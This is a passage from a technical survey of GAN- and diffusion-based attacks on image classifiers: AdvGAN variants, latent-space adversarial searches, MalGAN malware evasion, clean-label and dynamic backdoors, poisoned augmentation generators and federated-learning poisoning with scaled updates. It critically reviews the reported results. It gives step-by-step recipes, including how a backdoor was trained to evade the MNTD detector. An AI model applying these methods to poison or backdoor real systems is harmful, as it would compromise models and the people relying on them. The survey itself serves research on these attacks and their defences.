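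The public MNIST challenge was a harder test. Its organisers published a model trained against PGD, invited attacks on it and ranked them by the model's remaining accuracy. Among the standard attacks with access to the model's parameters, FGSM reduced accuracy to 95.2%, PGD to 93.7% and the optimisation attack to 91.7%. AdvGAN reduced it to 88.9%, the best result at the time. AdvGAN also ranked first among black-box attacks, reducing accuracy to 92.76%.

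These figures give the model's accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a better attack. *GE-AdvGAN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly quotes 92.76% as AdvGAN's success rate. The model misread only about 7% of the digits in that attack and 11% in the white-box one, including any it would have misread anyway. AdvGAN won the challenge, but the defence stopped most of its attacks.

### What the discriminator contributes

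Xiao and colleagues removed the discriminator in a test on MNIST, keeping the perturbation limit at 0.3. The attack's success rate fell from 98.3% to 91.1%, and to 86.2% when they also replaced the hinge term with a plain penalty on the perturbation's size. The discriminator therefore added about seven points of success, although its purpose is to make the images realistic. They didn't measure realism in this test, and they don't say whether they adjusted the weights of the remaining loss terms.

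Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, trained generators with values of α and β from 0.0001 to 1 and found a trade-off. Giving more weight to fooling the target raised the success rate, while the discriminator and hinge terms kept the images closer to the originals. They chose 0.01 for both α and β.

Even with a discriminator, AdvGAN can change images more than an ordinary attack does. Xie and colleagues compared it with ten-step FGSM on a VGG16 classifier for CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 15/255. AdvGAN succeeded 97.1% of the time with a PSNR of 25.7, while FGSM succeeded 90.5% of the time with a PSNR of 31.4. AdvGAN's squared pixel error was thus nearly four times as large.

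AdvGAN did better in a study with human judges, but under easier conditions. Xiao and colleagues showed 50 people pairs of photographs, one original and one altered, and asked which looked more realistic. The judges chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give. No pixel had changed by more than 0.01, less than three of the 256 brightness levels in a standard image. Almost any change that small is hard to see, so the result doesn't show how much of the realism came from the discriminator and how much from the limit on pixel changes.

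### AdvGAN++, GE-AdvGAN and NODE-AdvGAN

Later versions changed what the generator receives, how it trains and how it is built. *AdvGAN++* (Mangla, Jandial and colleagues, 2019) gave the generator the output of the target's last convolutional layer instead of the image, and the generator produced a complete altered image. On undefended models, the attack's success rate rose only slightly, for example from 94.7% to 97.2% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. Against adversarially trained models, it ranged from 20% to 43%.

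The comparison between AdvGAN++ and AdvGAN under defences is unreliable. Mangla and colleagues copied AdvGAN's figures from the earlier paper but swapped two of the three defences' figures. AdvGAN++ is still ahead once this is corrected, but its attacks were untargeted, whereas AdvGAN had to produce a particular wrong label. AdvGAN++ also loses a main advantage of AdvGAN, because the attacker must run every new image through layers of the target model.

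GE-AdvGAN aims at transfer, meaning success against models the attacker didn't train on. It changes the gradient that trains the generator.

1. The generator alters an image.
2. The attacker makes ten noisy copies of the result. A mathematical transform rewrites each copy as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine texture, and the attacker randomly strengthens or weakens these patterns.
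3. The attacker computes the source model's gradient for each copy, averages the ten and keeps only the signs.
4. The result replaces the usual gradient from L_adv.

A direction that raises the loss on all ten copies is less likely to depend on a quirk of the source model. Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with four source models and seven targets. AdvGAN's average success rate ranged from 24% to 45% across the source models, while GE-AdvGAN's was above 76% with all four. GE-AdvGAN outperformed the best competing attack by the most on adversarially trained models. With Inception-v3 as the source, it fooled one of these models 82% of the time, while the competing attack did so 50% of the time.

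However, the AdvGAN baseline in these tests looks poorly trained, so the improvement over AdvGAN is probably exaggerated. The baseline fooled Inception-v3, the model it had trained on, only 55% of the time with a limit of 16/255. Xiao and colleagues reported 100% success against Inception-v3 with a limit less than one-sixth as large, in a harder, targeted test on 100 photographs.

NODE-AdvGAN replaces the generator with a neural ordinary differential equation, a network that describes how an image should change from moment to moment. In practice the generator applies the same network five times:

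h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · F(h_k, t_k)

Here h_0 is the original image, F is the trained network, N is the number of steps and T is the total time, set to 0.05. This resembles PGD, except that F computes each step and the attacker needs no new gradient from the target.

Xie and colleagues also used different perturbation limits for training and attack. Training with a limit of 10/255 and attacking with 15/255 improved transfer, possibly because a tight limit forces the generator to learn changes that affect many models. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 for attacks trained on VGG16. The last row is FGSM with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next.

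| Attack | VGG16 itself | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 97.1% | 45.6% | 34.7% |
| NODE-AdvGAN | 97.5% | 45.6% | 40.6% |
| NODE-AdvGAN, lower training limit | 96.5% | 71.2% | 65.9% |
| FGSM with momentum | 81.9% | 57.7% | 52.0% |

Most of the improvement in transfer came from the lower training limit, which also helped the original AdvGAN. Without the lower limit, both generators did worse than FGSM with momentum on the two other models. Xie and colleagues chose 10/255 by testing transfer to three other classifiers, which a real black-box attacker couldn't do. The two targets in the table were not among those three, so the limit also seems to help against models not used to choose it.

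The gradient attacks in this comparison may have been weak. On a targeted CIFAR-10 task with full access to the model, ten-step FGSM succeeded only 15% of the time, compared with 85% for AdvGAN and 97% for NODE-AdvGAN. Even the untargeted version succeeded only 69% of the time on the same model. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) later tested the untargeted attack on ImageNet photographs, with a similar perturbation limit and the same number of steps, and reported that it fooled the model used to generate the examples 99.6% of the time.

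### Searching for a natural-looking mistake

An attacker can also leave the target image behind and look for misclassified images among a generator's outputs. The set of possible noise inputs is called the latent space, and nearby points in it usually give similar images. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, trained a GAN on unlabelled data together with an inverter, I, a network that estimates which noise input would produce a given image. The attack then looks for

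z* = argmin ‖z − I(x)‖ such that f(G(z)) ≠ f(x)

This is the closest point to the original image's own noise input that changes the model's answer.

1. The attacker uses the inverter to find the starting point I(x).
2. The attacker draws 5,000 points very close to it, generates an image from each and queries the target.
3. If no answer changes, the attacker widens the search by 0.01 and draws another 5,000 points.
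4. When some answers change, the attacker keeps the image whose point is closest to the start.

The attacker needs only the target's answers, but needs many of them. If the target's answer first changed in the tenth round, the search would have used 50,000 queries. A second version of the search, which starts wide and then narrows down, was about four times faster. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (2022) adapts the idea to StyleGAN2, which generates much more detailed images. Defenders can also search a latent space, as Defense-GAN does to clean an input before classification.

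People can interpret the changes, unlike FGSM's scattered noise. One classifier classified a handwritten 5 as a 3 after the search dimmed the digit's vertical stroke. The method also works on sentences, to which small numerical noise can't meaningfully be added. Zhao and colleagues changed "The man is walking his dog" to "The man is walking by the dog", which changed the output of a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another.

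Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dispensed with the original image altogether. Their GAN generates images by label, and the attacker asks for one label while searching for an image that the target gives another. The search minimises

−log f(y_target | x) + λ₁·L₁ + λ₂·L₂, with x = g(z, y_source)

The first term falls as the target's confidence in the wrong label rises. L₁ keeps z near a random starting point, so different searches give different images. L₂ is low when a second classifier, trained with the GAN, still assigns the intended label. This search uses the target's gradients, unlike the one by Zhao and colleagues.

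### Why people have to check the label

A small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, so the attacker can reuse the original image's label, but a latent search may change the correct label. Zhao and colleagues counted any change in the classifier's output as a success, though some of the new outputs may have been correct. To get a photograph of a church classified as a tower, the search narrowed the building, sharpened its roof or turned a tree into a tower. To get the Eiffel Tower classified as a church, it changed a woman into a building. A search that keeps widening will eventually find an image of a real tower, so by this criterion it can succeed even against a perfect classifier.

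Even with a good generator, many apparent successes can be ambiguous images, because the search selects images that the target model labels differently from the intended class. Suppose that 2% of a generator's 3s are ambiguous, and the target labels half of those as another digit but only 1% of the clear ones. Among 10,000 images, 100 of the 200 ambiguous digits and 98 of the 9,800 clear ones would count as successes, so about half the apparent successes would be ambiguous.

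*AT-GAN* (2019) points out that an image may satisfy the second classifier used by Song and colleagues without looking realistic to a person. Song and colleagues also showed each image to five online workers, who could choose a digit or say that the image showed none, and took the majority answer. On real MNIST digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time.

The researchers then attacked two certified defences, which prove that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel can alter the answer for certain images. They made 1,000 images of each digit, all of which fooled the target. Workers still recognised 86.6% of the images as the intended digit for one defence and 88.8% for the other, and the researchers reported these shares as their success rates. For the digit 1, the rates were only 48.3% and 57.3%.

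For perturbations of up to 0.1, the certificates capped the success rate of any attack on the same two defences at 35.0% and 5.8%. Song and colleagues say that they haven't broken the defences, whose guarantees cover small changes to existing images, not new images. The results still matter for a system that accepts pictures from anyone, because an attacker has no reason to stay close to an existing picture.

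### Malware and working programs

MalGAN, which Weiwei Hu and Ying Tan proposed in 2017, uses a GAN to help malicious software evade detection. Detectors often represent a program as a feature vector, a list of numbers recording facts such as which system functions the program uses. The attacker can only query the detector, and MalGAN's generator changes a malicious program's vector until the detector classifies it as harmless.

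This attack produces a feature vector that fools the detector, but someone still has to build a program that matches the vector, runs and does the same thing as the original. If the generator changes a 0 to a 1 to indicate an extra function, for example, the new program has to use that function. Some vectors may not match any program that could run. Editing the file to add one feature can also change others, such as its size, and a commercial product may check things the vector leaves out, including what the program does when it runs.

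An image classifier takes pixels as input, and any set of allowed pixel values gives a valid picture. An altered malware feature vector may not correspond to a working program, so a sound test has to build the altered program, confirm in an isolated environment that it still works, and submit the file itself to the complete detector. A success rate measured only on feature vectors shows a weakness in the classifier but doesn't measure how many real programs would evade the detector.

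### Transfer compared with newer attacks

Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-type photographs and a perturbation limit of 16/255. They usually used ResNet-50 as the source model. The table averages their results over three other convolutional networks, four transformers (a newer design for image classifiers) and five defences.

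| Attack | Type | Convolutional | Transformers | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-AdvGAN | GAN generator | 87% | 24% | 51% |
| CDTP | Trained generator | 98% | 61% | 54% |
| LTP | Trained generator | 99% | 79% | 53% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion model | 50% | 42% | 44% |
| FGSM with momentum | Optimisation | 50% | 23% | 32% |
| MEF | Optimisation | 94% | 82% | 60% |
| OPS | Optimisation | 99% | 95% | 82% |

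OPS, the strongest attack, computes gradients over many randomly transformed versions of the image and the source model. LTP, the best generator, learns to alter an image so that its internal features in a classifier are as far as possible from the original's. It needs no discriminator to judge realism, so a generator's attacks can transfer well without one. GE-AdvGAN worked well against convolutional networks, the only kind Zhu and colleagues had tested, but had little success against transformers.

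The success rates against defences include many images that the models would misclassify without an attack. Against the adversarially trained model, even ten-step FGSM without momentum, which transfers poorly, scored 39.7%, while LTP scored 41.1%. That model probably misclassifies nearly 40% of these photographs when there is no attack. Wang and colleagues also warn against comparing different types of attack too closely, since attackers can combine them. GE-AdvGAN fooled ResNet-50 less often than VGG-16, which would be odd if it had been trained on ResNet-50. The generators may therefore not have been tested under identical conditions.

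Targeted attacks transferred much less well. M3D, the best generator designed for them, had an average success rate of 47%, compared with 57% for the best optimisation attack. M3D's success rate was below 4% on four of the five defences.

### Realism and cost

Diffusion attacks are designed to make changes that look natural. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) credits DiffAttack with being the first to alter an image's representation inside a diffusion model instead of its pixels. Many of these attacks set no limit on how far each pixel may change, so their success rates are hard to compare with those in the table. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) compares several attacks on models other than the source model. The best attack that only recolours images succeeded 39.6%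 of the time. An earlier diffusion attack reached about 57%, and the two versions of the paper's own diffusion attack reached about 70% and 82%.

People can still notice the changes. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked 346 participants to rate how modified real and adversarial images looked. They tested three recolouring attacks and three diffusion attacks, but no GAN attack, and none of the six produced images that passed as unmodified. This test differs from that of Song and colleagues, since a person can notice that a picture of a dog has been edited and still call it a dog. An attack on an unattended system may only need images that people would still label the same way, but images that have to get past a human reviewer must also look unmodified.

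Speed is the clearest advantage of a trained generator. Xie and colleagues found that AdvGAN took 0.12 seconds to alter 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 1.08 for NODE-AdvGAN, 2.60 for FGSM and 17.10 for its ten-step version. Zhu and colleagues' generator altered 2,218 larger photographs a second, while the other attacks they timed altered 1.3 to 13.4.

None of these times includes training the generator. Xie and colleagues trained theirs for 150 passes over 50,000 images, or 7.5 million gradient computations through the target. A ten-step attack could alter 750,000 images directly with the same number of gradient computations. GE-AdvGAN computes ten gradients per image at each training step, which adds further computation. An attacker with a few thousand images and continued access to a source model would therefore save computation by attacking the images one by one. A generator makes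 more sense for an attacker who has millions of inputs, must alter each one immediately, or expects to lose access to the model.

Diffusion attacks such as DiffAttack go back to a separate computation for each image, so they lack this advantage. GANs are also used less often as baselines. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), which searches the latent space of the image generator Stable Diffusion, compares its method with seven recent attacks, six based on optimisation and one on diffusion.

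## Backdoor triggers and poisoned training data made by GANs

Backdoors, like adversarial examples, don't require a generative model. BadNets, the 2017 attack by Tianyu Gu and others, uses only a small patch and some false labels, but both are easy to notice. Researchers have since used GANs and similar networks to poison images without mislabelling them, vary the trigger, hide the poisoning in a tool that generates training data, and find triggers already in the data.

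### BadNets and its two weaknesses

In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) reproduced BadNets on CIFAR-10 before trying to improve on it. The attacker needs a way to add training data, such as publishing images that others collect or joining federated learning as a client.

The trigger was a 3×3-pixel black-and-white pattern in a corner of each poisoned image, and the false label was a target class such as "bird". Nothing else in a photograph of a truck predicts the label "bird", so the model learns to rely on the pattern. About 75 poisoned images among 50,000, or 0.15%, were enough for a very effective backdoor.

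However, the pattern is plainly visible, and a truck labelled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who checks. A classifier can narrow down which images to check. Turner and colleagues trained one on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 training images by loss, 100 of which were poisoned. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would contain 0.6 on average.

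An attacker could avoid false labels by adding the pattern only to correctly labelled bird images, but this barely works. Even with the pattern on 25% of the target class, or 1,250 images, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. The model can already recognise a bird from the rest of the picture, so learning the pattern helps it little.

### Clean-label poisoning in latent space

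Turner and colleagues made the poisoned images harder to recognise, so that a model trained on them would rely more on the trigger pattern. One of their two methods uses a GAN to blend each image with an image of another class.

1. The attacker trains a GAN on images of the target class and one other class.
2. The attacker takes an image x₁ from the target class and an image x₂ from the other, and searches for the noise vectors z₁ and z₂ whose outputs come closest to them.
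3. The attacker mixes the two vectors and generates a new image, x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂).
4. The attacker adds the trigger to x and gives it the label of x₁.

The number τ sets how far the image moves towards the other class. This is its meaning in the paper's pictures, although the paper's formula swaps the two weights. If the vectors had only two numbers each, z₁ = (1.0, −0.5) and z₂ = (−1.0, 1.5), then τ = 0.2 would give (0.6, −0.1), which is still much closer to z₁. A larger τ made the attack more successful but the labels less plausible. The researchers chose 0.2, at which every image they inspected still matched its label.

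The other method uses PGD instead of a GAN to make a training image harder for a separately trained classifier to recognise, and then adds the trigger. The change had an ℓ2 norm of 300 with pixel values from 0 to 255, or about five brightness levels for a typical value. With 75 poisoned images, this method succeeded more than half the time for five of the ten target classes.

PGD worked better than the GAN, especially when the researchers allowed larger changes to the images. The researchers suggest that this is because the GAN's blended images are blurry and have few clear features. A model may learn to use the pattern when an image contains little else, but still ignore it on a sharp photograph of a truck. PGD adds features of a wrong class, so the model learns to follow the pattern even when the rest of the image resembles another class. An experiment with random noise supports this explanation,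 since a little noise in the poisoned images helped the attack but a lot hurt it. The GAN was still useful, because mixing two images in its latent space worked better than mixing them pixel by pixel.

Turner and colleagues also made the pattern fainter, changing each of its pixels by 16 brightness levels, and repeated it in all four corners so that cropping and flipping during training wouldn't remove it. The attack still worked with PGD and 300 poisoned images. The attacker can also use the faint pattern in training and a full-strength one afterwards. The full-strength pattern succeeded almost always wherever the faint one succeeded more than 20% of the time. The model's accuracy on clean images stayed at about 92%.

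*HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper about a backdoor defence, tested the GAN version separately. With 25% of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 61% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, this took 1,250 poisoned images, compared with about 75 for BadNets. At a weaker setting, the attack planted no backdoor with either dataset.

### Triggers that vary

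A defender who finds one image with a fixed trigger can also copy the pattern and retrain the model to ignore it. *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes attacks that vary both the pattern and its position. The simplest fills a small square with random pixel values and pastes it in one of several places. The second trains a network, the Backdoor Generating Network (BaN), to make the squares.

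1. The attacker runs clean images through the target model and computes the usual loss, φ_c.
2. BaN turns random noise into triggers, and the attacker pastes them onto the images.
3. The attacker computes a second loss, φ_bd, which is high when the model doesn't give these images the target label.
4. The attacker updates the model to lower φ_c + φ_bd, and updates BaN to lower φ_bd.

BaN has no discriminator, so it isn't a GAN in the strict sense. The two networks in a GAN have opposing objectives, but BaN trains both the generator and the target model to lower φ_bd. Salem and colleagues say that GANs inspired the design and that the target model takes the discriminator's place.

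In both of these attacks, a backdoor with several target labels uses the trigger's position to determine the label. For example, a square at the top left might produce the label "cat" and one at the top right "ship". The third attack, c-BaN, also feeds the desired label to the generator, so the trigger's pattern determines the label and the trigger can go in any of the allowed positions.

All three attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of celebrity portraits. On CIFAR-10, models with a backdoor for every class were 92.0% to 92.1% accurate on clean images, compared with 92.4% for a clean model. Random squares worked as well as generated ones, so using a network to generate triggers didn't improve the success rate. It didn't guarantee varied triggers either, since BaN's triggers for MNIST came out nearly identical. Its loss didn't reward differences, and the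 researchers had to add more randomness to the network.

The generator lets the attacker add a loss term aimed at a particular defence. Salem and colleagues tested this with MNTD, a method that trains classifiers to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Of 50 such classifiers, 49 detected a model backdoored with c-BaN. The researchers then trained a similar classifier and used it as a discriminator while training c-BaN. Only one of the 50 detected the new model, while the backdoor's success rate and the model's accuracy on clean data each fell by less than one percentage point. This optional discriminator classifies models as backdoored or clean, rather than images as real or fake, so c-BaN still doesn't learn to imitate data as a GAN does.

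The attacks normally assume the attacker controls training. On MNIST, c-BaN needed triggers on 30% of the data to work perfectly. An attacker who can only poison the data can instead use a generator trained elsewhere. Generators trained on CIFAR-10 made triggers that worked every time on MNIST, with about 10% of the data poisoned. This share is far larger than the 0.15% poisoned in the BadNets test, and every poisoned image still has a false label.

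Varying triggers can also be faint. The researchers spread a trigger over a whole CIFAR-10 image and mixed it in at 10% strength, so that a pixel value of 0.40 under a trigger value of 1.00 becomes 0.46. The change was hardly visible, but the attack still succeeded every time, and the model classified clean images with 91.7% accuracy. Varying the trigger also complicates trigger recovery, a defence that some researchers carry out with GANs.

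### A poisoned GAN for data augmentation

Developers often enlarge a small training set with altered or generated copies of its images, which is called data augmentation. Many do this with someone else's published code or models. In *Augmentation Backdoors* (2022), Rance, Zhao and colleagues hid a backdoor in DAGAN, a GAN that takes an image and generates another of the same class. The developer gives each generated image the original's label.

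1. The attacker trains the GAN normally on every digit except 1.
2. Given a 1, the GAN learns to produce a 0 with a trigger pattern in a fraction p of cases, and another 1 in the rest.
3. The attacker publishes the GAN, and a developer uses it to enlarge a clean dataset.
4. The triggered 0s inherit the label 1, so the developer's classifier learns to read a triggered 0 as a 1.

The developer's original data stay clean, and reading the GAN's code doesn't reveal the backdoor, because it is in the GAN's parameters. In the table, triggered accuracy is the share of triggered images that received the attacker's label. Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters, and the researchers used 50 of its classes.

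| Share of triggered outputs, p | MNIST, clean | MNIST, triggered | Omniglot, clean | Omniglot, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3% | 0% | 84.1% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 75.9% | 38.6% | 53.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.50 | 83.3% | 99.7% | 29.7% | 53.3% |
| 0.75 | 60.3% | 85.1% | 26.2% | 100% |

Even in the best MNIST result, clean accuracy fell by 16 percentage points, which a developer would notice on such an easy task. On Omniglot, the attack worked perfectly only on a classifier that misclassified three out of four clean characters. The triggered accuracies for Omniglot are all multiples of 1/15, which suggests that the test used very few images.

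The backdoor may not have caused the whole drop. The "no attack" classifier appears to have been trained without a GAN, so poor generated images could account for part of it. A classifier trained with a DAGAN that had no backdoor would be a better comparison. Rance and colleagues suggest that the task was too hard for DAGAN, which normally copies an image's features without identifying its class, whereas the backdoor requires it to recognise a 1 and draw a 0 from scratch.

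The attack isn't clean-label poisoning in the usual sense, because a picture of a 0 labelled 1 is visibly wrong. It is called clean-label because nobody changes a label. The attack goes unnoticed only if nobody looks at the generated images, which developers often feed straight into training.

Two attacks in the same paper that did not use a GAN did better. One rotated some CIFAR-10 images by 45 degrees and changed their labels. It reached 100% triggered accuracy and 94.7% clean accuracy, compared with 94.4% clean accuracy without the attack. The other used AugMix, which combines ordinary image transformations. The attacker chose the AugMix settings so that correctly labelled images changed the model's parameters in nearly the same way as backdoored images would. This attack reached 95.8% triggered accuracy and lowered clean accuracy from 83.8% to 79.1%.

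### Finding a trigger that already exists

A company that pays outsiders to label its images faces a different attack, in which the attacker can change the labels but not the images. The trigger must therefore be a property that some images already have, such as a colour cast. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, used a GAN to find such a property.

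Natural triggers tend to reduce accuracy, because some ordinary test images have the same property and the model misclassifies them too. Earlier methods that exceeded a 50% success rate often lost more than eight percentage points of clean accuracy. Relabelling fewer images usually reduces accuracy less, so the attacker wants a property that a model can learn from very few examples.

Xu and colleagues searched for such a property with a conditional InfoGAN, a GAN with a third network. The generator G takes a real image x, its label y and a switch c, which is 0 or 1. The discriminator D judges whether an image is real, and the recogniser Q tries to tell from a generated image which way the switch was set. The objective is

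min_{G,Q} max_D E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x, c, y), y))] − λ·E[log Q(c | G(x, c, y), y)]

The first two terms are the usual conditional GAN objective. They keep the generated images close to natural ones, so whatever the switch changes should also vary among real images. The third term rewards G for making the two settings easy to tell apart. −log Q falls from 0.69 to 0.01 as the probability Q gives the correct setting rises from 0.5 to 0.99. The constant λ weights this term against the others and was 0.25 for CIFAR-10.

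All three networks also receive the label, and the switch is independent of it. This encourages G to vary images within each class instead of changing their class, for example from cat to dog. The switch came to control colour on most datasets and features such as stroke thickness on MNIST.

1. The attacker uses Q to score every training image outside the target class by how strongly it shows the c = 1 property.
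2. The attacker changes the labels of the highest-scoring images to the target class.
3. The company trains its model on the unaltered images and the partly false labels.
4. To use the backdoor, the attacker runs an image through G with c = 1.

The poison rate is a percentage of the training images outside the target class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, of which 5,000 belong to the target class, so a rate of 0.1% means 0.001 × 45,000 = 45 false labels. In CIFAR-100, which also has 50,000 training images but only 500 per class, the same rate means about 50 false labels. The table shows attack success rates for the full method and for versions with one part removed.

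| Version | CIFAR-10, 1% (450 labels) | CIFAR-10, 0.1% (45 labels) | CIFAR-100, 0.1% (about 50 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 98.5% | 45.9% |
| No discriminator | 9.0% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| No recogniser term | 42.9% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| No class label | 98.9% | 85.3% | 34.6% |

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, clean accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average and by at most 0.5 points for any class. At 1%, the CIFAR-10 model was 92.6% accurate on clean images. A rate of 0.1% wasn't enough on CIFAR-100, where the attack needed 0.5%, or about 250 false labels, to succeed 92.1% of the time.

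This attack needs the discriminator, whereas removing it from AdvGAN lowered success by only about seven points. Without the discriminator in this attack, G probably learned patterns that only Q could recognise, which were useless against another model. The comparison without the recogniser term is less informative, because the researchers replaced the learned trigger with a hand-picked one, the darkness of the image.

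An attacker with access to only 10% of the training images still succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100. But using the backdoor requires digital access to the input, so the attacker can't just put a sticker on an object, as with a patch. In these tests, it also required the image's true label.

The success rate also doesn't measure whether the altered image still shows the original object. When G wasn't given the class label, it tended to make every image look alike. A new classifier trained on those images with their original labels was only 14.3% accurate, although the attack succeeded 85.3% of the time. When G was given the class label, a classifier trained the same way reached 91.2%, compared with 93.9% for one trained on ordinary images. This suggests that the images still show the original objects, but G could have left a trace of the label that a classifier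 detects and a person doesn't. Asking people what the images show would be a better test.

### Backdoors inside generators

*BAAAN* backdoors the GAN itself by training one generator against two discriminators, one for the normal data and one for the data the attacker wants. Setting the last number in the noise vector to −100, a value that ordinary noise never reaches, activates the backdoor. A GAN trained to draw CIFAR-10 objects then drew handwritten digits, while its normal images had an FID within 2% of a clean GAN's. The attacker has to control the training. In *VagueGAN*, Faisal and Jhuma (2025) claim that a backdoor carries over from a GAN into an image-generation pipeline built on Stable Diffusion, but their evidence is weak. They trained on a single image, pasted a square onto the generator's input and found that the same area of the output changed by 0.0236 on a scale from −1 to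 1. This generator receives the whole input image, so a pasted square could show through without any backdoor, and they didn't test an unpoisoned generator for comparison. They also take a detector's 30% precision as a sign of stealth, but 30% of the inputs were poisoned, so random guessing would have the same precision. One would expect that result whether the backdoor was well hidden or didn't exist.

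### Diffusion models in place of GANs

Developers now often use diffusion models to enlarge small datasets, and attackers can poison those models' output too. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hid a trigger in images from Stable Diffusion. Like Turner and colleagues, they worked in latent space and kept the labels correct.

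1. The attacker converts a training image into Stable Diffusion's latent representation and adds some noise, giving z.
2. The attacker changes this to z′ = (1 + w)z + b, using the same w and b for every image. For example, w = 0.1 and b = −0.02 would turn a value of 0.50 into 0.53.
3. The attacker adjusts w and b until a separate classifier assigns the resulting images to the target class, whatever they show.
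4. While generating extra images of the target class, the attacker applies a limited version of this change to some of them. The diffusion model then removes the remaining noise, which also makes the trigger harder to see.

Twenty people who had learned what triggers typically look like tried to find the one poisoned image in each group of five. They were wrong 80.2% of the time, compared with 80% for guessing.

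The attacker poisoned 20% of the target class. The table compares the attack's success rate with the best result from six older attacks, with or without generated images, and with the success rate of Turner and colleagues' method on generated images. The first three datasets are samples with 100 real images per class.

| Dataset | Diffusion attack | Best older attack | Turner and colleagues' method |
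|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 sample | 98.3% | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| ImageNet sample, ten classes | 72.4% | 40.9% | 7.3% |
| Celebrity portraits sample | 97.6% | 75.2% | 0.5% |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 53.2% | 19.5% | 0.1% |
| Cars | 39.9% | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| Pets | 69.1% | 32.4% | 0.2% |

The diffusion attack succeeded 71.7% of the time on average and barely affected clean accuracy. Xiang and colleagues attribute the low figure for cars to that dataset's 196 classes. These results are compatible with the 2019 paper, which used full-sized CIFAR-10 and a trigger that could be fully visible when the attacker used it. Xiang and colleagues used much smaller datasets and tuned every attack to be invisible.

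They explain the older attacks' failure much as Turner and colleagues explained why a patch on real birds doesn't work. If a poisoned image is still easy to recognise, the model can learn to classify it with little reliance on the trigger. After one of the older attacks added its trigger to ImageNet images, a clean classifier's average confidence in the correct class was 0.33 for real images and 0.45 for generated ones. With the diffusion attack, it was 0.38 for generated images.

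The attacker designs the trigger to push images towards the target class even in an unpoisoned classifier, so some of the attack's successes might occur without a backdoor. The main comparison omits the baseline needed to check this, which is the success rate against a model trained on clean data. However, when the trigger was added to images that did belong to the target class, the clean classifier's average confidence in that class was only 0.38 on ImageNet and 0.23 on pets. The trigger alone is therefore unlikely to explain success rates of 72% and 69% on images from other classes.

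In the main tests, the attacker also knew the architecture of the developer's model. When the attacker designed the trigger on a different architecture, the success rate ranged from 50% to 98% across three datasets and three models.

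## Poisoning federated learning with GAN-made data

A client in federated learning can poison the shared model by training on mislabelled data. For example, to make the model classify 3s as 8s, the client labels pictures of 3s as 8s, trains on them and uploads the resulting update. But a client that holds only 5s and 6s has no 3s to mislabel, so some attacks use a GAN to generate the missing images. In other attacks, the client already has suitable images and uses a GAN to make poisoned data that do more damage or are harder to detect.

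### Generating the missing class

*Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) proposed an attack by a client that behaves normally at first.

1. The attacker joins the training and receives each new global model.
2. It uses the model as a discriminator to train a generator, as Hitaj and colleagues did, until the generator can imitate a class that only other clients hold.
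3. It gives the generated images a wrong label.
4. It trains its local model on them and computes an update.
5. It multiplies the update by a scaling factor and uploads it.

The attacker wants to change how the model treats a whole class, so the generator only needs to produce representatives of that class. These must resemble real images in the features the model uses. If the generator has collapsed to one style of 3, the model may learn to misclassify only that style. Relabelling a pattern that no person would recognise as a 3 may have no effect on how the model classifies real 3s.

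*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* credits PoisonGAN, a later attack, with a model that was more than 80% accurate on both the poisoning task and the main task. Accuracy on the poisoning task is the attack success rate, so a high figure is bad for the operator, although the paper's statement that the model "retained" this accuracy makes it sound like a sign of resilience. The main-task figure means little without the accuracy of an unattacked model. On MNIST, where a clean model can exceed 99%, a drop to 80% would mean at least twenty times as many errors.

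*PoisonGAN* (2021), by some of the same researchers, presents the generation step as a separate method, Data_Gen, which uses successive versions of the global model to imitate a chosen victim's data. The researchers used it in label-flipping and backdoor attacks and found both effective on a prototype federated learning system.

### Scaled updates

Scaling is meant to cancel the dilution caused by averaging over the N clients in a round. Suppose the attacker wants to replace the global model M_t with a poisoned model X. The update that would do so exactly is

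u_attacker = N·(X − M_t) − Σ u_honest

The attacker doesn't know the honest clients' updates, but late in training these tend to be small and partly cancel out, so N·(X − M_t) is usually close enough.

In a round with ten clients, suppose one parameter is 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 0.70. An ordinary update of +0.20 would raise it by only 0.02. If the attacker sends +2.00 and the nine honest updates average −0.01, the new value is 0.50 + (2.00 − 0.09)/10 = 0.691.

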